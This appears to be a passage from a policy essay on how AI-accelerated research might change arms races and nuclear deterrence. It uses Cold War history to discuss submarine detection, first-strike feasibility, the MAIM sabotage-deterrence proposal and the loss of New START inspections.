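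Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* cites another measurement of the same model. METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, found that Mythos Preview could work for at least 16 hours, near the limit of what METR's existing tasks could measure. Neither result is evidence that the model could disable a nuclear command system like the one in the war game by Schneider and colleagues. An attacker would also need a way into that system and some knowledge of its secret software.

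### Why organisations set much of the pace

Anthropic builds its own models and wants to use them, so it should face fewer obstacles than a defence ministry. Yet Claude writes so much code there that human review has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. AI may eventually take over some of the human judgement involved. In an internal experiment using difficult points in real research sessions, Claude matched a human researcher's judgement about what to do next 51 per cent of the time in November 2025 and 64 per cent in April 2026.

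Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, expect human and organisational change to limit the pace of AI's effects on society more than AI's capabilities do. Neely (2026), in *The neglected quadrant in AI strategy*, summarises their example from medicine: AI may find drugs faster while clinical trials still take years, so the useful question is whether to redesign the trials. In an earlier essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor argued that safety requirements slow the adoption of AI where mistakes have serious consequences, a description that fits weapons well.

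Armed forces also have to learn to use what they buy. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026) quotes Richard Danzig, a former secretary of the US Navy, who compares a force that cannot absorb AI to a guest at a feast whose jaw is wired shut. He thinks AI's military impact depends mainly on how well armed forces absorb it.

This argument is persuasive for peacetime, but organisations can change their rules, even though they can't change the time a missile takes to fly. After Sputnik, the Pentagon got Polaris to sea about three years early by putting missile tubes into a submarine already under construction. A frightened government could likewise accept fewer tests of an AI-designed weapon and a greater risk that it would fail. Estimates of how much time AI saves therefore have to account for how much risk the buyer will tolerate.

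### A scenario for finding submarines

In a paper from OpenAI, Pruet and colleagues describe a scenario in which science moves much faster than shipbuilding. They suppose that by 2030 AI has sped up progress in undersea sensing tenfold. They present this as an illustration and do not predict dates.

The decade from 2030 to 2040 would then produce a century of progress at the old pace, so sensors in 2040 would be as good as planners had expected them to be in 2130. On these figures, the last of the twelve Columbia-class submarines the United States plans to build would retire in about 2080. Before that submarine deployed, undersea sensing would already have reached the level planners had expected fifty years after its retirement.

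The argument depends almost entirely on AI speeding up research tenfold. If AI only doubled the pace, sensors in 2040 would be as good as planners had expected for 2050, when the fleet would still be fairly new. The sensors expected for 2080 would arrive in 2055, rather than in 2035 as they would with a tenfold speedup. Pruet and colleagues acknowledge that there are very few measurements of AI's effect on science and no sound way to project it. OpenAI also sells the technology. The two papers are not independent warnings, because Pruet is one of the three people who wrote the Los Alamos paper.

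Superconducting sensors could plausibly detect submarines, because a metal hull slightly disturbs the earth's magnetic field and these sensors can pick up very small disturbances. Today's superconductors need a lot of cooling, which makes them awkward to use at sea. AI has shown some promise in the search for materials that would work at higher temperatures, though Pruet and colleagues knew of no confirmed breakthrough.

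Someone would still have to turn the discovery into a network. A magnetic sensor that can detect a submarine one kilometre away covers about three square kilometres, so a patrol area of a million square kilometres needs about 320,000 sensors. With a range of ten kilometres, about 3,200 are enough. But the submarine's magnetic disturbance weakens with the cube of the distance, so ten times the range requires about a thousand times the sensitivity.

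A scientific advance could therefore make it possible to build a network of sensors that detects submarines, but the network would still be expensive. Ships would have to lay thousands of sensors in deep water, where the submarines' owner might notice them, and each sensor would need power and a way to transmit its data. The owner could also use faster science to make its submarines' hulls harder to detect, although it would have to refit the submarines.

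## What the five episodes predict if weapons are developed faster

AI speeds up computer work far more than it speeds up building, testing and training, so weapons development will probably get faster unevenly. The five episodes happened when a new weapon usually took most of a decade to develop. Some of the patterns they share depended on that pace, but others would hold even if development were faster.

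### Which patterns would survive

Demonstrations alarmed people more than weapons in service did. Sputnik caused an uproar when the Soviet Union had no operational ICBM. American tracking of Soviet submarines threatened deterrence far more, but it caused no public alarm because nobody demonstrated it publicly. SDI is a partial exception, since a speech was enough to worry Soviet leaders. This pattern should hold if weapons are developed faster, but the alarm would be justified more often. The R-7 entered service about two and a half years after its first successful flight in August 1957, so Eisenhower could safely stay calm. That would not be safe if a rival needed only six months between first flight and service, and with software there may be no interval at all.

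Secrecy led American analysts to overestimate Soviet missiles from December 1957 until September 1961, when they could count launchers. The error lasted almost four years, which is about 40 per cent of a ten-year development cycle but nearly all of a four-year one. With the shorter cycle, a government could design and field a weapon against a nonexistent threat before anyone corrected the estimate. Faster development would probably also produce more underestimates, since analysts tend to expect the old pace to continue. American analysts underestimated Soviet progress towards a first atomic bomb and the Soviet ICBM build-up of the late 1960s, so secrecy is a better predictor of large errors than of overestimates in particular.

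Governments also kept building after they learned that a threat was smaller than they had feared. Kennedy asked for 800 Minuteman missiles four months after his analysts had dropped their claim of a missile gap. A government that can build quickly could in theory wait for better evidence before it orders anything, but Kennedy already had that evidence when he ordered the missiles. Faster production would also leave less to cancel. If an arsenal takes six years to build at a steady rate and analysts correct their mistake after four, the government can still cancel the remaining third. If the arsenal takes three years, the correction comes a year after the last missile is built.

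Rivals usually found an answer within a few years. Polaris went to sea about three years after Sputnik, and Soviet MIRVs entered service four years after American ones. Precision strike took far longer to match, because other countries could copy a bomb but not the satellites, command centres and trained crews that made it useful. AI should make designs easier to copy, but it should help much less with building satellites and command centres or training crews. In AI itself, followers have been quick. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, in September 2024, and DeepSeek released a similar model, R1, four months later.

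Alarmed governments had time to adjust because new weapons were fielded slowly. Faster development could shorten that time. The Soviet Union had only four ICBM launchers nearly four years after Sputnik, and the United States never fielded Reagan's missile shield. How much time a government would lose depends on who speeds up and how soon each side notices what the other is doing.

### How long a rival would be exposed

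Suppose one state, the developer, starts a secret weapons programme. Its rival, the defender, detects the programme after D years and then needs R years to field an answer. The weapon enters service after L years. The defender's window of vulnerability, in years, is

D + R − L

If the result is zero or less, the answer is ready in time. The figures in this table are invented to illustrate the sum.

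| | Detection (D) | Answer (R) | Weapon in service (L) | Warning time (L − D) | Window (D + R − L) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old pace | 4 | 8 | 10 | 6 | 2 |
| Everything faster | 2 | 3 | 4 | 2 | 1 |
| Defender's answer still slow | 2 | 8 | 4 | 2 | 6 |
| Detection still slow | 4 | 3 | 4 | 0 | 3 |

Speed alone does no harm here, because if development, detection and response times all halve, the window of exposure halves too. If the developer gets faster but the defender still needs eight years to answer, the window triples from two years to six. If both sides build quickly but detection still takes four years, the defender learns of the weapon on the day it enters service and stays exposed for the three years it needs to respond. Unequal access to AI and secret development therefore matter more than speed itself.

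The warning time also limits the defender's chance to attack preventively. At the old pace, the defender has six years to attack, bargain or wait. If detection is slow and development is fast, it has no warning time. Secrecy therefore makes a preventive attack less likely but leaves the defender exposed for longer, unless the defender attacks on suspicion alone, as Debs and Monteiro warn it might.

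A long window is not always dangerous. The Soviet Union spent four years without MIRVs after the United States deployed them, but it could still have retaliated. The sum also assumes that the defender starts from nothing when it detects the programme, but Polaris was already an official programme ten months before Sputnik, which is why the American response came so soon. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) recommends this kind of general preparation. It proposes that the United States make its AI industry more resilient and develop ways to counter AI-improved weapons, instead of trying to win the race to advanced AI or to slow it down.

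In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), a collection from RAND and the University of Pennsylvania, two contributors disagree about whether a fast race to artificial general intelligence (AGI) is dangerous. AGI means AI that can do most important tasks at least as well as people. Sarah Kreps thinks the danger lies in a long, ambiguous period before AGI arrives, when states cannot tell how far their rivals have got, so a faster and more open race could be safer. Miles Brundage expects a faster race to make companies and governments cut corners on safety and security.

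Kreps's argument holds if detection speeds up along with everything else, as in the second row of the table. But competition gives each side a reason to hide its work, and a fast, secret race would look more like the last row.

### Two recent Sputnik moments

In the summer of 2021 China launched a rocket carrying a glide vehicle, which flew around the world and came down in China. American officials knew about the flight, but the alarm began in October, when the *Financial Times* reported it. General Mark Milley, the most senior American officer, said the test was very close to a Sputnik moment. China said it had tested a reusable spacecraft.

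The weapon, if it was one, combined two old ideas. In the late 1960s the Soviet Union deployed missiles that could enter a partial orbit, and in 1990 it first flew a gliding warhead. Together they would let a warhead approach the United States from the south, away from its main warning radars, and turn on the way down. But the United States already could not stop a large Chinese missile attack, so the test changed little about what either country could do to the other.

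DeepSeek's R1 caused the second scare, in January 2025. The investor Marc Andreessen called it AI's Sputnik moment, and the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion of its market value in a day. Langan Riekhof and Lin put R1 in the same category as Sputnik because both upset a belief about a rival, in R1's case that China could not produce competitive AI at scale.

DeepSeek published its model, so anyone with enough computers could test it within days, but people kept arguing about how many chips and how much money the company had used. China published nothing useful about the glider, though any force of such missiles would need launchers that satellites could look for. Neither event led to a military crisis. Both fit the pattern that alarm follows a public display, and the glider case shows that publicity can matter more than the test itself.

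### Could an AI lead defeat a nuclear deterrent?

Nuclear deterrence has survived partly because destroying a retaliatory force costs more than enlarging it. Pimpale (2026), in *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence*, argues that AI could reverse this cost ratio. If a missile costs $1 million and the interceptor that stops it costs $10 million, a country can add missiles for less than its rival spends to stop them. If AI cuts the interceptor's price to $100,000 and the missile's price stays the same, the rival can stop each added missile for a tenth of what it cost to build.

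A country with such an advantage could then try to build everything a disarming first strike requires. Radar satellites might find moving submarines by their wakes, and satellites that fire pulses of laser light might find stationary ones up to 200 metres down in clear weather. Underwater drones would then follow the submarines. The radar satellites would also look for mobile missiles on land, and tens of thousands of interceptors in orbit would shoot down any missiles launched in retaliation.

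Pimpale expects AI to make military hardware about ten times cheaper by the mid-2030s, but the interceptor in the example becomes a hundred times cheaper. A tenfold fall would only lower its price to $1 million, the same as the missile's.

Even a tenfold fall in costs would be hard to achieve. Pimpale cites the accounts of two rocket companies, which spend between 31 and 51 per cent of their money on making and launching their products and the rest on research, engineering and administration. If AI did the rest for free, total costs would fall only by a factor of two or three. For a tenfold fall, production and launches would also have to become 68 to 80 per cent cheaper. Pimpale notes that the price of components also includes a lot of engineering. A star tracker, which measures which way a satellite is facing, can cost over $100,000 although its parts may cost only a few thousand. This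 example is good evidence for small electronics made in small numbers, but weaker evidence for engines and fuel tanks.

In a longer study, *Can AI Enable Nuclear Counterforce Strike?*, Pimpale envisages about 100,000 interceptors in orbit. If missiles burn for three minutes, then by the earlier calculation about 320 interceptors could reach those launched from one site, which might be enough to stop the missiles that survived a first strike. If the missiles burned for only two minutes, about 80 interceptors could reach them, although the owner might now be able to afford four times as many interceptors.

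Fearon doubts that AI will make a disarming strike usable. In his chapter for Kreps and colleagues, he argues that such a strike would depend on thousands of uncertain steps that nobody could test together in advance. If it depended on 1,000 independent steps, each of which worked 99.9 per cent of the time, all of them would work only 37 per cent of the time. Planners would improve those odds by building in spares, but they could not measure by how much. Bunn and Tsipis made a similar objection to calculations of a Soviet strike on American silos.

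Fearon also lists things a threatened state could do without having advanced AI of its own:

- It could disconnect its nuclear command system more thoroughly from outside networks and send orders using printed tables of random codes.
- It could deploy decoys, which make the attacker's search much harder.
- It could choose routes or methods of attack by tossing coins in private, since no computer can predict the result without the necessary information.
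- It could stop relying on missiles and hide nuclear weapons on the seabed or inside the enemy's country.

Some of these remedies would be dangerous, so crisis stability could get worse even if deterrence survived an AI lead. A bomb hidden in a foreign port might preserve deterrence, but its discovery could start a war. Fearon accepts that states may take costly and risky measures to keep their ability to retaliate, and suggests that Russian worries about American missile defences helped lead to the Poseidon nuclear torpedo.

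An essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US Army's academy, says that AI can also help the side that is hiding. For example, underwater drones could imitate a missile submarine, and software could insert false images into a satellite's pictures. The essay predicts that leads in this contest will be short and hard to judge at the time.

Pimpale agrees that a defender can build tunnels and decoys fairly quickly, but thinks the country with better AI would find ways around them faster than the defender could invent new ones. That country would need two to five years to reach a first-strike capability once its lead was large enough. Pimpale puts the current American lead over China at about seven months and is unsure which country will end up ahead. Tighter secrecy and AI that helps improve itself might widen the gap. Pimpale also concedes that the pace of experiments would limit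 any speed-up.

Submarines may be the hardest forces to adapt. Generous and colleagues find it unclear whether any credible modification to existing systems would protect them against weaknesses that AI discovers. Still, American leaders were never tempted into a first strike, even though the US Navy tracked Soviet submarines. The historical evidence favours Fearon's view that a leader would be unlikely to risk such an attack.

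Pimpale's argument about fear is stronger, but history supports it only in part. Pimpale expects rivals to enlarge their arsenals and rely more on launching at the first warning, even before the satellites and interceptors are finished. After Reagan's speech, the Soviet Union funded research and argued over treaties, but there is no sign that it raised its alert level. It prepared to launch its missiles quickly because accurate American missiles already existed. This suggests that a plan to build weapons for a disarming strike would first lead to spending and diplomatic disputes, and that changes in posture would become more likely once the weapons existed.

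### Would a state attack a rival's AI programme?

The speed of AI's effects should influence the temptation to attack, as the rate of change does in Powell's model. Pruet and colleagues argue that if AI's benefits grow gradually with the resources invested, a country that is behind loses more by attacking than by waiting. If a small addition of computing power suddenly produces a decisive advantage, that country has a stronger reason to attack first. They also describe an intermediate case of "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary at a few things, such as hacking, and ordinary at others. A country's belief that it has time to respond can itself be stabilising.

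In 2025 Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a form of deterrence based on the threat of sabotage, which they called mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM. A state that tried to get far ahead in AI would expect its rivals to disable its projects, by covert sabotage or cyberattack if possible and by bombing data centres as a last resort.

IAPS's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* divides the argument into three claims. The first is that China would expect to lose almost all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly everything. The second is that China would therefore sabotage American projects, and the third is that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. If each claim had a 70 per cent chance of being right, given that the ones before it were, the whole argument would have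 a 34 per cent chance of being right.

The first claim rests on a commitment problem. AI Frontiers' *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* argues that an American promise to use superintelligence peacefully would not reassure Russia, just as Reagan's offer to share SDI did not reassure Gorbachev. In this account, the main danger is that the leading country could develop and field new weapons of every kind faster than anyone else, which would keep opening new windows of vulnerability.

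Carrying out the threat would be much harder. According to *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay by a RAND analyst, neither the United States nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. Intelligence about the other side's progress would seldom be good enough to justify a war, and there is no obvious point at which to attack. Nuclear deterrence has a clearer trigger because a country knows when it has suffered a nuclear attack.

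MAIM might also weaken as technology improves. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) predicts that more efficient software and distributed computing will eventually make very large data centres unnecessary. If AI projects also became very resistant to sabotage and hacking, states could threaten them only with missile strikes, which would risk nuclear war if the target were a nuclear power.

Burdette and Demelash (2025), in *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, conclude that preventive war over AGI is unlikely in absolute terms. They think it is more likely if a state already has AGI and wants to preserve its monopoly than if a state wants to stop a rival from getting one. The published version of their report, quoted by Clark (2025) in *Import AI 430*, identifies four factors: the expected change in the balance of power, how well an attack would work,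 what the attacker would lose, and whether leaders think conflict with the rival is inevitable. Slow adoption of AI lowers the risk. So does spreading out and strengthening data centres, because an attack then achieves less.

The five episodes support the first conclusion, since none of them led to a preventive attack. The evidence on monopolies is mixed. The United States had a monopoly on the atomic bomb from 1945 to 1949 and did not attack the Soviet Union to keep it. But in 2025 the United States and Israel, which almost everyone believes has nuclear weapons, bombed Iran to stop it from getting them. Unlike China and the United States, Iran could not retaliate with nuclear weapons.

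Leaders' beliefs about AI may matter more than its true abilities. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) suggests that policymakers may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, which would make preventive war less likely but also make them careless about losing control of AI. Clark sees a dilemma here, because convincing leaders of how powerful AI could become might increase the risk of an attack.

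RAND exercises give some support to that worry. In *Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025), participants advised the American government on how to respond after someone had developed AGI. Those who thought AGI gave a lasting advantage to whoever got it first wanted a more aggressive response that would have bypassed the government's normal procedures. This is only evidence about the advice people give in an exercise with no real consequences.

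China might have little interest in attacking anyway. Karl Mueller, who also contributed to Kreps and colleagues, points out that China could let American companies do the expensive research, steal or copy the results and try to use them better. Sabotaging the research would then leave China with less to steal or copy. If attacks come, the history of nuclear programmes suggests that they are more likely to be covert, since killing scientists has been more common than bombing. Mueller includes AI researchers among the possible targets.

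### What satellites cannot count

The Cold War comparison is weakest on who makes the technology and how much of it others can see. Governments ordered the missiles and chose when to deploy them, whereas private companies build the leading AI models and some publish them for anyone to use. The Modern War Institute contrasts this with the isolated scientists of the American and Soviet bomb projects. Open publication could help a country that is behind respond to a new weapon sooner, but also makes agreements between governments harder to enforce.

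AI models, unlike missile silos, also have uses in almost every field. The same model can design a medicine or a missile, and an inspector trying to find out which would have to see a good deal of commercial and military work. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, call this a "dead zone" for arms control. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to make military AI recognisably different from civilian AI, for instance by using separate hardware. Companies might join to win government contracts, but a state seeking surprise would have good reason to cheat.

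Satellites can photograph a data centre, and analysts can estimate its computing power. But Brundage notes that one country may operate a data centre in another, that the same chips can do many kinds of work, and that better algorithms get more from the same hardware. Analysts had a similar problem in the 1970s, when they could use satellites to count silos but not the warheads inside. Inspectors might do better if companies accounted for most of their computing and special chips confirmed how they had used it, but these methods need much more work.

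In 1949 American aircraft detected the Soviet atomic test within weeks by collecting radioactive dust on paper filters. The Modern War Institute expects no equivalent sign when superintelligence arrives. Pruet and colleagues add that a discovery made inside a small data centre may be impossible to detect from outside. They also warn that AI could rediscover a rival's technical secrets without spying. Outside researchers independently worked out public-key cryptography, a way of sending coded messages without first sharing a secret key, years after British intelligence had invented it and kept it secret.

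A physical weapon still requires physical work, which outsiders have some chance of observing. In the invented ten-year programme of the previous section, making all the computer work ten times faster raises the physical share of the work from half to about 90 per cent. This favours detecting missiles and submarines, provided that someone is watching. It does not help detect a cyber weapon, which can be developed entirely on computers.

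Governments have lost one of their best ways of checking each other's nuclear weapons. New START let the United States and Russia each make up to 18 inspections a year, and on some of them inspectors could choose a missile and count its warheads. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of the pandemic and never resumed. Russia suspended its participation in the treaty in February 2023, and the two countries soon stopped exchanging detailed data. When New START expired in February 2026, both countries also lost the legal right to inspections. No other treaty lets either country inspect the other's nuclear forces.

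The United States and Russia still have satellites, although their New START promise not to interfere with each other's has lapsed. A separate 1988 agreement requires them to give at least 24 hours' notice of long-range missile launches, which reduces the chance that someone mistakes a test for an attack. These notices do not show how many warheads are on the missiles that stay in their silos.

If the US Air Force went back to putting three warheads on each of its roughly 400 Minuteman missiles, the total would rise from about 400 to about 1,200, but the silos would look the same from above. Russian planners would have to estimate the number, and they would have good reason to estimate high.
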